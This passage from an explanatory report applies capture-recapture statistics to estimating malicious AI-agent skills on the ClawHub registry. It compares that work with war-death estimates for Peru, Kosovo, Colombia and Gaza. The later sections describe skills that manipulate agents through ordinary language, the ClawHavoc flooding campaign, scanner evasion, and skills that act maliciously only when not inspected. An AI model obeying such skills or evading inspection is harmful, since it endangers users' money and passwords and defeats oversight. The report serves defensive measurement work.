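The inexact matching linked records by what the action did, so it confused different actions that had the same effect. The first test on customer orders gave an interval coverage of 94.0%, but repeating the test with 30 different sets of random losses gave 89.3%. Matching by exact identifiers instead raised coverage to 94.8% for customer orders and 94.6% for computer systems.

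In the customer-order data, the wider interval solved the problem of losses in blocks, raising coverage to about 95%. It did not solve the problem of shared loss rates, a form of unequal visibility that makes some sessions easier to observe than others in every log.

Losses that depend on the action are especially hard to notice. When these losses were a fifth higher among actions invisible in the final state, the intervals were barely wider than before, but fewer than one in five contained the true number. When the losses were four fifths higher, coverage recovered to 90.7%, but only because the average interval had widened from 39 actions to about 1,900. As with the scanner lists, the data contain no reliable sign that the assumption has failed.

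Takamatsu and colleagues describe textbook research that found the same weakness in a different kind of correction. In a set of mathematics textbooks, 821 entries were cited by no other entry. Deleting 10% of the citations at random raised the count to 889, and a formula that allows for random omissions brought it back to 821.4. When the missing citations were instead those between different books, the uncorrected count was 878 and the formula gave 494, which was much further from the true number.

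### Language models as the lists

Researchers have also begun to use language models' findings as lists. Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT (2026) estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. According to Theodoro, it treats each of several "audit lenses", or ways of examining the application, as a separate list.

Dependence is as much of a problem here as with scanners. One model may miss the same flaws through every lens, and lenses that look for different kinds of flaw will rarely find the same ones. Snyk also notes, in its introduction to the VulnBench JS 1.0 benchmark, that language models can vary between runs or stop after finding one example of a repeated pattern.

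Parit Kansal (2026) applied capture-recapture to label errors, which are wrong answers in a dataset's answer key. Several language models each listed the labels they classified as wrong. Theodoro reports that the resulting intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count. An interval can contain the true number 95% of the time and still be too wide to guide a decision. As an extreme example, "at least as many as we found" is always right if every finding is genuine, but it sets no upper limit.

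### What remains after a single campaign

Good-Turing estimation needs only one series of tests to estimate the probability that the next test will reveal something new. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose reviewers draw 400 confirmed malicious skills at random and classify them by attack technique. They find 30 techniques, of which 8 occur once and 4 occur twice. To estimate the probability that the next skill will use a new technique, they divide the number of techniques seen once by the number of skills examined, which gives 8 / 400, or 2%.

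To see why this works, let *pᵢ* be the probability that a randomly chosen skill uses technique *i*. The probability that the technique is absent from the first *n* skills and then appears in the next one is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all techniques gives the probability of something new. The expected number of techniques seen exactly once in *n* + 1 skills is

(*n* + 1) × Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ,

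so dividing it by *n* + 1 gives the same probability. The proof does not require the techniques to be equally common or their frequencies to follow any particular distribution. It does require each skill to be a random draw from the same population.

The number of undiscovered techniques is harder to estimate. A 2% chance of finding a new technique could come from one technique used in 2% of skills or from 200 techniques each used in 0.01%. Chao's lower bound is 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 remaining techniques, but there could be many more. Neither the 2% nor the 8 measures how many malicious skills exist, since a technique may be used in one skill or in hundreds.

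Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and the parts of the code it reaches are like species. The residual risk is the probability that the next input will expose a new error.

Good-Turing estimation gives a residual risk of zero if the campaign has found no errors, which is too optimistic. Böhme instead estimates the probability of reaching new code. If 50 parts of the code were each reached by exactly one of a million inputs, that probability is at most about 50 in a million. The probability of reaching new code is an upper limit on the residual risk, as long as any input that exposes a new error also reaches new code.

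Many fuzzers adapt as they run by modifying inputs that have already reached new code. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed that this makes the standard estimates far too low. The chance of finding a given error rises during the campaign, so the early inputs don't represent the later ones. An AI agent that follows up its own leads during a security audit changes its search in a similar way, so estimates based on its findings are likely to be too low for the same reason.

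Even a correct estimate applies only to the method that produced the data. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies related estimators to the brands and websites that language models mention when asked the same questions repeatedly. It notes that the names found depend on the number of calls, the model's configuration and how the researchers extract names from the answers. A thousand runs of one audit prompt reveal nothing about flaws that only a different prompt would find, and Petrel's repeated scans for MCP servers have the same limitation.

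## Counting the victims of war and repression

Human rights statisticians use multiple-systems estimation to estimate how many people died in a war or under a repressive government, including those no organisation recorded. Unlike the inspection and logging trials, this work starts without a known total, but later lists or surveys have partly tested the estimates for Peru, Kosovo and Gaza.

### From testimonies to an estimate

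Counting victims begins with defining who is a victim. *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Krüger and Ball, 2014) assessed a register of the Kosovo war's dead compiled by the Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade and its partner in Kosovo. The register covers anyone who died or disappeared in connection with the conflict from 1998 to 2000, whether civilian or fighter. It includes 281 civilians who died from causes such as wartime hunger or lack of medicine, but leaves out people who died in traffic accidents or ordinary crimes.

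The compilers reviewed 18,001 people. They confirmed 13,517 as war victims, left 1,603 undecided and rejected the other 2,881, about one in six. Those rejected included 1,308 people who turned out to be alive, some of them in Serbian prisons.

The next step is to match records across lists. *How many Peruvians have died* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) matched six lists for Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. It used only records with a forename and both surnames, which excluded about 22% of the deaths reported to the commission. Excluding incomplete records need not bias the estimate if a record's completeness is unrelated to whether other lists include the person.

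The team also standardised spellings, so that surnames such as Llanque and Yanque, which could belong to the same person, appeared together. Two groups made every matching decision separately and agreed 94% of the time. The rules were therefore fairly consistent, although both groups could still have missed the same matches.

The analysts then divide the deaths into groups with more uniform visibility, called strata, usually by place, time or perpetrator. The team in Peru split the country into 58 regions. They checked how well the models fitted while making the division, but looked at the estimates only after finishing it. In four cases they switched to the second-best model because the best one implied a negative number of deaths.

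Finally, they fit a model to each stratum, add up the results and report the estimate separately from the number of named victims.

### Peru's missing overlaps

Peru's war lasted from 1980 to 2000 and was mainly between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The Peruvian Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Final Report* gives the most probable number of deaths as 69,280, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,552. The lists of names behind this estimate contained 24,692 different people. Earlier figures, based on reports of violent events rather than lists of names, ranged from about 23,000 to 35,000.

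The commission attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path, 30% to the state and 24% to others or to unknown perpetrators. The guerrillas' larger share was unusual in Latin America, where state forces had killed far more people than guerrillas in countries such as Guatemala and El Salvador.

The estimate for the Shining Path was the most difficult. Ball and colleagues combined the four smallest lists, from human rights groups and the Red Cross, into one. That left three lists:

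| Lists that recorded the death | Attributed to the state | Attributed to the Shining Path |
|---|---|---|
| Commission only | 3,888 | 8,768 |
| Ombudsman only | 1,639 | 35 |
| Human rights groups only | 2,532 | 251 |
| Commission and ombudsman | 554 | 59 |
| Commission and human rights groups | 627 | 105 |
| Ombudsman and human rights groups | 1,140 | 2 |
| All three | 1,184 | 23 |
| Total | 11,564 | 9,243 |

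About 95% of the Shining Path's known victims appeared only on the commission's list. The commission had to investigate every perpetrator, whereas the other organisations concentrated on the state, which had signed human rights treaties.

The usual formulas are unreliable with so few shared names. The log-linear formula with all pairwise interactions divides by the number of deaths on each pair of lists, and that number is 2 for the ombudsman and the human rights groups. Applied to the whole country, the formula gives about 143,000 unrecorded Shining Path victims. A third name shared by those two lists would have reduced the estimate to about 95,000.

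Ball and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the number of victims of the state and the Shining Path together in each region, then subtracting the estimate for the state alone. This made the overlaps between the lists larger, but it mixed two groups of victims that the lists covered very differently.

The national counts show how much that can matter. The ombudsman's list and the human rights groups' list usually depended on each other, so one can simply merge them and use the two-list formula. This gives about 20,300 victims of the state, close to the published 20,458, and about 22,750 of the Shining Path. Estimating both groups together and subtracting the state's victims instead gives 28,280 for the Shining Path. The extra 5,500 or so come entirely from mixing the two groups. The Shining Path's victims were more likely than the state's to be on the commission's list but much less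 likely to be on the others, so the lists overlap too little when the groups are combined. The published figure for the Shining Path is even higher, 31,331, though it comes from separate models for each region.

### A lower estimate and the reply

In 2019, the economist Silvio Rendon proposed estimating the Shining Path's victims directly in the nine regions with enough shared names, then extrapolating to the other regions. This gave 18,341 victims, with an interval of 15,637 to 21,045. Rendon estimated that about 48,000 people died in the whole war, and that the state killed more of them than the Shining Path did.

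Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, two of the original analysts, replied that this was impossible. Peru's women's ministry had since published another list of victims, including many killed by Shining Path. *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Ball works, reports that the lists contained 19,636 different Shining Path victims, more than Rendon's estimate of the total. This count includes victims whose records named no perpetrator but whom the analysts judged Shining Path likely to have killed.

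Rendon answered in *A truth commission did not tell the truth* that an estimate is a range, and that the new count of 17,687 was inside it. But that count leaves out victims whose records named no perpetrator, while the estimate of 18,341 includes them. With those victims included, the count is 19,636. This is above 18,341 but still inside the range, so the new names rule out the central estimate but not the upper end.

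The upper end is hard to believe, however. The ministry's list contained 4,340 of the 10,634 Shining Path victims on the older lists, or 41%. If the true total were 21,045, the ministry's list would have contained 9,002 of the 10,411 victims missing from the older lists, or 86%. Some families who had already testified to the commission may not have reported the death again, but this would have to be very common to explain such a large difference.

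Missed matches could also make the lists appear to contain more people than they do. HRDAG calculated that Rendon's lower estimate of 15,089, which leaves out deaths with no named perpetrator, would be possible only if the true number of matches were at least 63% higher than the number found. For the main estimate of 18,341, the number of matches would have to be only about 30% higher, but even then the lists would have to include every victim.

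In *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, Ball also called the nine regions unrepresentative. Rendon replied that they contained 44% of the documented deaths and covered five of Peru's seven broad regions. But the method could only use regions where several organisations had recorded Shining Path killings, and unrecorded deaths may well have been more common elsewhere.

Rendon's criticism of the subtraction method is stronger. A model of the combined deaths can predict fewer deaths for some combination of lists than the model of the state's deaths alone, which implies a negative number of Shining Path victims. The selected models did this in 26 of the 58 regions. In 14 regions they fitted the counts perfectly, which suggests overfitting. Rendon found only one region where the subtraction met all the standards the original team had set for its models.

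Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020), in *Supplemental Materials to "Reality and risk"*, simulated both methods in the nine regions under a range of possible totals. In five regions, Rendon's estimate was lower than the number of victims already named, which never happened with subtraction. In three, subtraction had the smaller error for every total consistent with the number of named victims. Rendon objected that the comparison was circular, because a method that gives larger estimates will look better if the simulation assumes a larger total. The objection is fair for the largest totals, but the named victims set a minimum. The original method was weak, but its estimate for the Shining Path agrees better with the later list than Rendon's does.

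### The effect of a seventh list

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and David Sulmont added the ministry's list in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*. The ministry's digital archive had been lost, so they rebuilt the list from published PDF files. The rebuilt list contained 20,468 different people, and merging it with the other six lists brought the number of named victims to 34,962.

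The new list can be used to test the 2003 estimate of 69,280 victims. If that estimate were correct, the new list would contain about 30% of all victims and, if it reached all victims equally, about 30% of the names on the older lists. It actually contained about 34% of those names, which gives a total of about 60,000 victims under the two-list formula. This calculation ignores all differences in visibility between victims, but it suggests that the 2003 figure was roughly right and perhaps somewhat high.

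The number of names on the six older lists had fallen by 11%, from 24,692 to 21,951. The researchers call the difference between the two versions of the data minimal and attribute it to an extra quality check. The drop is not minimal, and Rendon was right to ask for an explanation.

They fitted the latent-class model that Manrique-Vallier had developed, and the total depended heavily on how they divided the data:

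| Analysis | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study of 2003 | 69,280 | 61,007 to 77,552 |
| Six lists, no division by region | 80,562 | 67,470 to 111,808 |
| Seven lists, 12 regions | 64,212 | 56,634 to 73,063 |
| Seven lists, 26 regions | 59,900 | 56,518 to 67,089 |
| 26 regions, missing perpetrators filled in, diffuse prior | 65,958 | 61,462 to 75,387 |
| 26 regions, missing perpetrators filled in, conservative prior | 58,234 | 56,741 to 61,289 |

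Someone who tries several divisions could choose the one that gives a convenient answer. To prevent this, two of the researchers ran the calculations without telling the third the results. The third then decided how to subdivide the regions, based only on how the war had developed there.

Of the named victims, 3,216 had no recorded perpetrator. In 2003, the team put such deaths in the "other" category, which understated the numbers attributed to both main parties. The new model estimated who was probably responsible from the victim's region and the lists that included the victim. It assigned about 1,900 of these deaths to the Shining Path and 1,100 to the state. This assumes that, among victims in the same region and on the same lists, the perpetrator was equally likely to go unrecorded whoever was responsible. That could be false if witnesses were more afraid of reprisals for naming one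 side.

The last two rows of the table use the same data and model, but their intervals do not overlap. They differ only in the prior distribution for the chance that a victim is on a given list. The diffuse prior treats all chances as equally likely in most regions. The conservative prior favours higher chances, averaging about two thirds. The researchers recommend the result from the conservative prior, but the ministry's list, the longest of the seven, contained only about 35% of the victims they estimated. The conservative prior therefore lowers the estimated total, and a fair range for Peru would include both results.

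The finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is more robust than the estimate of total deaths. In the model, the probability that this finding is true is practically 100% under the conservative prior and about 90% under the diffuse one.

### Kosovo's register of names

*Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo* (Ball, Betts and colleagues, 2002), prepared for the trial of former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević, estimated how many Kosovo Albanians were killed between March and June 1999. Its four lists, drawn from interviews and exhumations, contained about 10,000 reports of named victims. Matching reports of the same person reduced these to 4,400 people. The estimated total was 10,356, with an interval of 9,002 to 12,122. Two analysts programmed the estimate separately, using different software, and got identical results.

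The court needed to know how many people died, when and where. Ball and colleagues therefore made estimates for two-day periods and found that killings and refugee departures rose and fell together. Both almost stopped around 6 April and 23 April. The pattern was consistent with a campaign by Yugoslav forces and did not match the timing of NATO air strikes or guerrilla activity. An error that affects every period equally would change the total but not this pattern.

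The Kosovo Memory Book, which lists 13,517 confirmed victims, later made a check possible. Krüger and Ball compared it with ten other databases and concluded that it was probably missing at most a few tens of deaths. The compilers had used other organisations' reports as sources, so the comparison was not fully independent. But the register recorded more deaths than any other database in nearly every period and region, and a separate evaluation by the economist Michael Spagat reached much the same conclusion.

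The estimate of 10,356 and the register's total of 13,517 measure different things. The register covers three years and all ethnic groups, and it includes 3,212 soldiers and police officers. Its 10,305 civilians include Serbs, Roma and people who died in 1998 or 2000, so the closeness of that number to the estimate does not confirm the estimate. If the estimate covers only Albanian civilians, as the 2002 report states in one place, it must be too high. If the lists behind it also included some guerrillas, it could be about right. Anyone could make a closer comparison by filtering the register by date, ethnicity and status.

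The register can also help to choose between the two identifying assumptions that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues applied to the same four lists. Setting the highest-order interaction to zero gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths, which is more than the register's 15,120 confirmed and undecided victims of all ethnic groups over all three years. Assuming that two of the interview lists were independent gave 9,691, which is below that total and therefore possible.

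### Colombia's incomplete records

In 2022, Colombia's truth commission, its special court for the armed conflict and HRDAG published the results of a much larger project, which merged 112 databases. Many records did not state who was responsible for a death, or even whether it was part of the conflict.

The project filled these gaps by multiple imputation. A model predicts each missing value from the rest of the record, with some random variation, and repeats this to produce several completed datasets. Analysts estimate the total from each dataset and combine the results. If these totals differ, the final interval is wider.

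The project attributed 450,664 documented killings between 1985 and 2018 to the conflict. It estimated that the total could be as high as 800,000 if killings that no database recorded were included. The lower number depends partly on predictions about which deaths belonged to the conflict. A registry that used predictions to fill in missing verdicts should also publish the number of skills that people had confirmed as malicious.

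### Gaza during the war

The estimates for Peru, Kosovo and Colombia came after most of the killing had ended. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) gave an estimate while the war was continuing. It used three lists of people who had died from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024: hospital records from the health ministry, reports submitted to the ministry's online survey, and death notices on social media. The social media list extended earlier work by the monitoring group Airwars, which had compared names from public sources with the official lists.

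The estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. That is 70% higher than the 37,877 deaths the ministry had reported. *The Lancet*'s press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza 'exceptionally high' and under-reported*, wrongly calls the estimate 41% higher, which is the share of the estimated deaths that the ministry's count missed. The estimate leaves out deaths from disease, hunger and the collapse of medical care.

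Two of the lists came from the same ministry, so their independence is doubtful. Families may have used the online form because no hospital had recorded the death, which would reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too high. But when a whole family died, there may have been nobody left to fill in the form or post a notice. Such deaths would tend to be missing from both lists, making the estimate too low. Jamaluddine and Checchi (2024) published the data and code, so other researchers can test different assumptions.

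A household survey provided a check that did not depend on overlapping lists. Spagat and colleagues asked 2,000 households in Gaza which of their members had died, and estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The two studies' totals are not directly comparable, because the survey covers six more months of war. But the ministry's count for the longer period was also more than a third below the survey's estimate, similar to the 41% that Jamaluddine and colleagues found.

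Surveys can miss families in which everyone died, and people may misremember dates or count distant relatives as household members. But those errors have little to do with how a hospital list overlaps with a social media list, so the rough agreement is better evidence than a second capture-recapture model of the same three lists would be.

### What registries can copy

Peru shows why a registry should look for different kinds of lists. More lists from organisations that concentrated on the state would have done little to improve the estimate for the Shining Path. Similarly, a fourth scanner that looks for known malware will add little information about skills that manipulate an agent through ordinary language. Reports from users who lost money or passwords could add more, because they don't depend on a scanner recognising the attack. If one kind of malicious skill is on only one list, it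 is better to publish a count for that kind than to estimate its total by subtraction.

Rendon could reanalyse the Peruvian estimate because the commission had published anonymised records showing which lists each death appeared on. The equivalent for a registry is a table of confirmed malicious skills by scanner, month and type, with the matching rules and how often two people applying them agreed. Whoever chooses the groups should not see the estimates first, as in the blinded part of the Peruvian work.

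Any report should also list the documented minimum separately. In Peru, different methods and assumptions gave totals from 48,000 to more than 80,000, but nobody disputed that many thousands of the named people had died. Even a minimum can fall when analysts find duplicates or false reports, so it should have a date and an explanation of how analysts checked it.

The comparison between deaths and tools is limited because tools can change. Researchers could still add evidence to the Kosovo register more than a decade later because the deaths themselves had not changed. But a publisher can change a skill at any time, so two scanners may give different results because they checked different versions, and both may be right.

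The criteria are also much clearer for deaths. It can be hard to decide whether a killing was part of a war, but the Kosovo researchers confirmed 13,517 cases and left 1,603 undecided, so confirming all the undecided cases would raise the number of victims by only 12%. The ClawHub registry's reviewing system judged 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious, so a small change in the threshold could multiply the number of skills counted as dangerous. The unit is clearer as well, since two people with the same name are always two victims, whereas identical copies of a skill may be counted once or separately.

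Registries are easier to study than war deaths in one respect, because reviewers can draw a random sample from a catalogue of all current skills, flagged or not. No complete list exists of the people who died in a war, so nobody can sample them this way.

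## What evasion, flooding and removal do to the estimate

Unlike the victims of a war, publishers of malicious skills can control how visible their skills are to the people counting them. They can evade scanners, upload hundreds of copies of a skill, or change it after somebody has checked it. Registries and security companies also alter the counts when they remove skills or pass on each other's findings. Whether the two-list estimate, *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, is too high or too low depends on how each act changes the two lists and their overlap.

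### Items that no list can catch

Suppose a registry has 1,000 malicious skills, including 300 that no scanner can find. Two scanners work independently, and each finds half of the other 700. The lists have 350 skills each and 175 in common, so the estimate is 350 × 350 / 175 = 700, with a 95% interval of about 650 to 750. The 300 hidden skills don't affect any of these three counts, so they can't be detected from the counts.

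*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) shows that when many items have almost no chance of being on any list, estimates of the total can have a very large, sometimes unlimited, expected error. It proposes estimating only the number of items whose chance of being found is above some threshold. In simulations, this gave smaller errors even as an estimate of the total. For the registry above, an honest claim would be that it has about 700 malicious skills of the kinds these scanners can find.

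An item that no scanner flags may still be detectable from other kinds of evidence. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub's reviewing system used such evidence to judge 50 skills malicious that none of the three scanners had flagged. Some of these skills may not have been hiding anything, because the system also judges tools malicious if they openly promote abuse, even when they contain no malware.

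Governments can make killings harder to record. During Syria's civil war, internet shutdowns raised the suspicion that the government was hiding atrocities. The political scientist Anita Gohdes reported in Good Authority that killings by the state were significantly more frequent during shutdowns than at other times. Gohdes (2014) also used multiple-systems estimation to estimate the percentage of killings that nobody had documented, and found no systematic link between that percentage and the shutdowns. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone*, Gohdes had two other reasons for rejecting the hiding explanation: fighting increased on the day before a shutdown, and the victims during one were more likely to be civilians.

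The estimate alone could not rule out that deaths were being hidden. If a shutdown kept some deaths off every list, the estimated percentage would not include them and might not rise. How serious this is depends on how many names the documentation groups could still collect after the connection returned.

### Items that only one kind of scanner can catch

Some malicious skills are visible to a scanner that examines code but not to one that examines language, or the reverse. Let *u*₁ be the share of malicious skills that the first scanner cannot find at all, *u*₂ the same share for the second, and *h* the share that neither can find. If each scanner independently finds a fixed proportion of the skills it is able to find, the estimate is approximately

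*N̂* = *N* × (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂) / (1 − *u*₁ − *u*₂ + *h*).

The estimate is too low when *h* is greater than *u*₁ × *u*₂, and too high when it is smaller. For 1,000 malicious skills:

| Only the first scanner can find | Only the second can find | Neither can find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 700 |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 1,067 |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 1,800 |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |
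| 24% | 24% | 16% | 1,000 |

Skills that only one scanner can find therefore raise the estimate only if each scanner misses some kinds entirely. The estimate is right in the fourth row because the first scanner can find every kind of skill. It is also right in the last row, but only because two errors cancel.

If publishers switch from malicious code to malicious instructions, the estimate can rise or fall even though the number of malicious skills stays the same. Anyone comparing estimates from two dates should therefore check whether the kinds of attack have changed.

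### Scanners that share what they know

Two scanners each find 300 of 1,000 malicious skills and have 90 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 1,000. Then the second scanner's maker copies half of the 210 skills only the first had found. Its list grows to 405 and the overlap to 195, so the estimate falls to 623, with an interval of about 586 to 660. If it copies all 210, the estimate is 510, which is just the number of skills the two scanners found between them.

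Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, describe the same problem in disease registers and records of drug users. When a doctor refers a patient to a clinic, the patient appears on both lists, but the second appearance does not help estimate how many patients both lists missed. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured" and compare them to fish that researchers set aside from the first catch and count again in the second.

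Security companies often share information. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes how ClawHub looks up each new skill's hash in VirusTotal's database and submits the skill to VirusTotal if there is no match. A list of skills that ClawHub blocked would therefore not be independent of VirusTotal's. Scanners can also share a method. SkillSpector builds on the method of the vulnerability study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, so the two probably miss some of the same problems.

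Published counts can also be copied from earlier reports. In early February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, 354 of them from one account. A few days later, *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, gave the same three numbers in its timeline of the attack. Those numbers very probably came from the earlier report, so the agreement does not confirm them.

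When lists pass people to one another, an estimate from three lists can be too low or too high. Jones and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 people and applied the usual log-linear model with all pairwise interactions. When two otherwise independent lists each passed some of their people to a third, the estimate was 173,800. When the lists also depended on each other in other ways, it was 306,500. Neither 95% interval contained 200,000.

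The analyst can correct the first of these errors by ignoring everyone on the third list and applying the two-list formula to the rest, which gives an estimated total of 198,900. Similarly, when two independent scanners both report to a shared database, a registry could compare only the skills that are missing from the database. This works only if the scanners do not also copy from each other or from the database. Jones and colleagues recommend recording who referred each case and when, so that analysts can remove likely copies.

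### A flood from twelve accounts

ClawHavoc was a campaign that flooded ClawHub with malicious skills from late January 2026. Koi (2026), the security company that named it, had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on the site, and a researcher checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills (11.9%), of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the known malicious share had fallen to about 7.7%. The share still on the site was lower, because the 824 include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

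Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February and traced them to just 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 677 and 390, or 90% of the total. Fewer than 12 attackers may have been behind these accounts. PolySwarm, another security company, thinks that some may have been hijacked, and notes that many of the skills connect to the same server. OpenSourceMalware linked two of the accounts because skills from one downloaded files that the other had put on GitHub.

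Counts of the same wave differ widely. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from the largest account when it published its figures, while OpenSourceMalware counted 354 and Antiy counted 677. Estimates of the malicious share of ClawHub in those weeks include Snyk's confirmed minimum of 1.9%, Koi's 11.9% and Bitdefender's figure of about 17%, as cited by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Antiy's 1,184 packages would be 30% of the 3,984 skills in Snyk's historical copy, so Antiy may have counted several versions of some skills.

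A flood of copies makes the two-list estimate extremely unstable. Suppose a registry has 100 different malicious skills, and two scanners each find half of them independently. A publisher then adds 400 copies of one new malicious skill, for a total of 500:

| Scanners that recognise the copies | First list | Second list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
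| Only the first | 450 | 50 | 25 | 900 |
| Both | 450 | 450 | 425 | 476 |

The estimate depends mostly on whether each scanner recognises a single template. If the analyst merges the copies first, as with accidental duplicates, the estimate is about 100 in all three cases, close to the true number of different skills, 101.

The usual interval would also be far too narrow. If a scanner finds either all or none of an account's packages, the effective number of independent finds is the square of the total number of packages divided by the sum of the squares of the accounts' package counts. For Antiy's 12 accounts this is 1,184² / 614,722, or about 2.3, so the 1,184 malicious packages may provide little more information than two independent finds.

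### How phishing researchers chose a unit

Phishing has the same problem, since a criminal can create thousands of web addresses for one fake bank site. In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied capture-recapture to two phishing reports covering 80 days. They counted "scams" (groups of phishing attempts that behaved alike) and netblocks (groups of 256 neighbouring internet addresses) rather than web addresses. They estimated that the two reports together captured about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the netblocks.

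One likely reason for the difference is that a netblock can host several scams, and noticing any one of them is enough to include the netblock in a report. If each scam independently has a 40% chance of being noticed, a netblock with three has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of being included. The same probably applies to skills and their publishers, so a registry could list nearly all malicious publishers and still miss most malicious skills.

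The total depends on the rule used for merging. One rule in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* treats reported addresses as one attack if they share a hostname and target and were reported within seven days of each other. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted nearly two million attacks in nearly four million reports from May 2024 to April 2025. A publisher who knows the rule can choose how many times an attack is counted, so merging by only one characteristic is risky.

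### Decoys in the Storm botnet

Decoys are harmless items that look like members of the population, and they usually raise the estimate by adding false entries to the lists. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues (2008), in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, found many decoys when they measured Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Their crawler queried each computer in the network for the addresses of others. On a typical day, counting identifiers would have given over 900,000 infected computers and counting internet addresses would have given over 300,000, but the real number was probably below 40,000.

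Many of the false entries came not from Storm's operators but from other researchers exploring the network and from opponents flooding it with fake computers to disrupt it. One burst on 10 March 2008 added about 5,000 fake computers, which the crawler discarded because they never answered its messages. The crawler used a new random identifier for each message, so over time it looked like millions of infected computers to everyone else. Registries could have a similar problem if security researchers upload test skills that imitate attacks.

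A programming mistake in Storm limited genuine infected computers to 32,767 possible identifiers. Kanich and colleagues used this to test two earlier methods of separating Storm's computers from ordinary file-sharing users on the same network. In one day's data, 35% of the computers belonged to Storm. One method put the figure at 94%, and the other identified only one computer as Storm's.

Removing decoys can make the count too low. Kanich and colleagues warn that a botnet operator could pass off some infected computers as researchers' machines, so that people counting infections would leave them out. Anyone who filters suspected test skills out of a registry's list should report how many they removed and why.

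### Removal and later changes

Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills for removal. Removal protects users but invalidates a later comparison with Koi's list. Suppose a first scanner finds 400 of 1,000 malicious skills and the registry removes 360 of them. A second scanner then finds half of the 640 that remain, including 20 of the 40 from the first list that are still listed. The estimate is 400 × 320 / 20, or 6,400, instead of the original 1,000.

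The overlap is too small because the registry removed only skills that were on the first list. If the registry publishes its removals, the analyst can estimate the remaining skills separately. Of the 40 skills left from the first list, 20 are also among the 320 on the second, so the estimate is 40 × 320 / 20 = 640. Adding the 360 removed skills brings the total back to 1,000. The analyst can also avoid the problem by running both scanners on one archived copy of the registry.

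Random removals distort the estimate less. As with the MCP servers that Petrel scanned, if skills are removed at random and none are added, the estimate is right for the date of the first scan. If skills are added and none are removed, it is right for the date of the second scan. If both happen, it is too high for either date.

A harmless skill that becomes malicious between the scans has the same effect on the estimate as a new arrival. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, relied on outside content that could change their behavior after a review. A skill that is malicious only when it isn't being inspected belongs with the items that no list can catch.

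### Open-population models

Open-population models allow for arrivals and departures. They use capture histories. *Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) gives the example 0 0 1 0 1, for an animal caught on the third and fifth of five occasions. If animals that leave cannot return, this one must have been present but missed on the fourth occasion.

George Jolly and George Seber separately published the classic version in 1965. It needs at least three scans. Suppose they take place in January, February and March. Let *n* be the number of malicious skills found in February, *m* the number of those already known from January, and *r* the number of February's finds that appear again in March. Let *z* be the number of skills found in January and March but missed in February. The estimated number of January's finds still present in February is

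*K* = *m* + *n* × *z* / *r*,

and the estimated total in February is *n* × *K* / *m*.

Suppose a registry has 800 malicious skills in January. Half of them disappear by February and 600 new ones arrive, so February's total is 1,000. Half of those disappear by March. Each scan finds half of the malicious skills present at the time. January's scan finds 400 and February's finds 500, with 100 in common, so the ordinary two-list estimate is 400 × 500 / 100 = 2,000. March's scan finds 125 of the 500 skills found in February, and another 25 that were found in January but not in February. *K* is therefore 100 + 500 × 25 / 125 = 200, and the estimate is 500 × 200 / 100 = 1,000, the true number for February.

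The model assumes that the skills found in February and the known skills missed that month have the same chance of appearing in March. Reporting breaks this assumption. If the registry immediately removed half of February's finds, about 63 would appear in March instead of 125, and the estimate would rise to about 1,500. Replacing *n* in the formula for *K* with the number of finds left on the site corrects the estimate, but the analyst needs the registry's removal records.

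The model also cannot estimate the total for the first or last scan, and it still leaves out skills that no scan can find. If an attacker republishes a removed skill under a new name, the model counts it as one departure and one arrival. A scanner upgrade also violates the assumption of equal chances if it mainly helps find attacks the scanner used to miss.

Waiting for the population of skills to settle is unlikely to improve the estimate. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub grew from under 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 scanned by April. More than three months after ClawHavoc was first disclosed, Unit 42 was still finding new skills that used the campaign's infrastructure, including some from 17 May.

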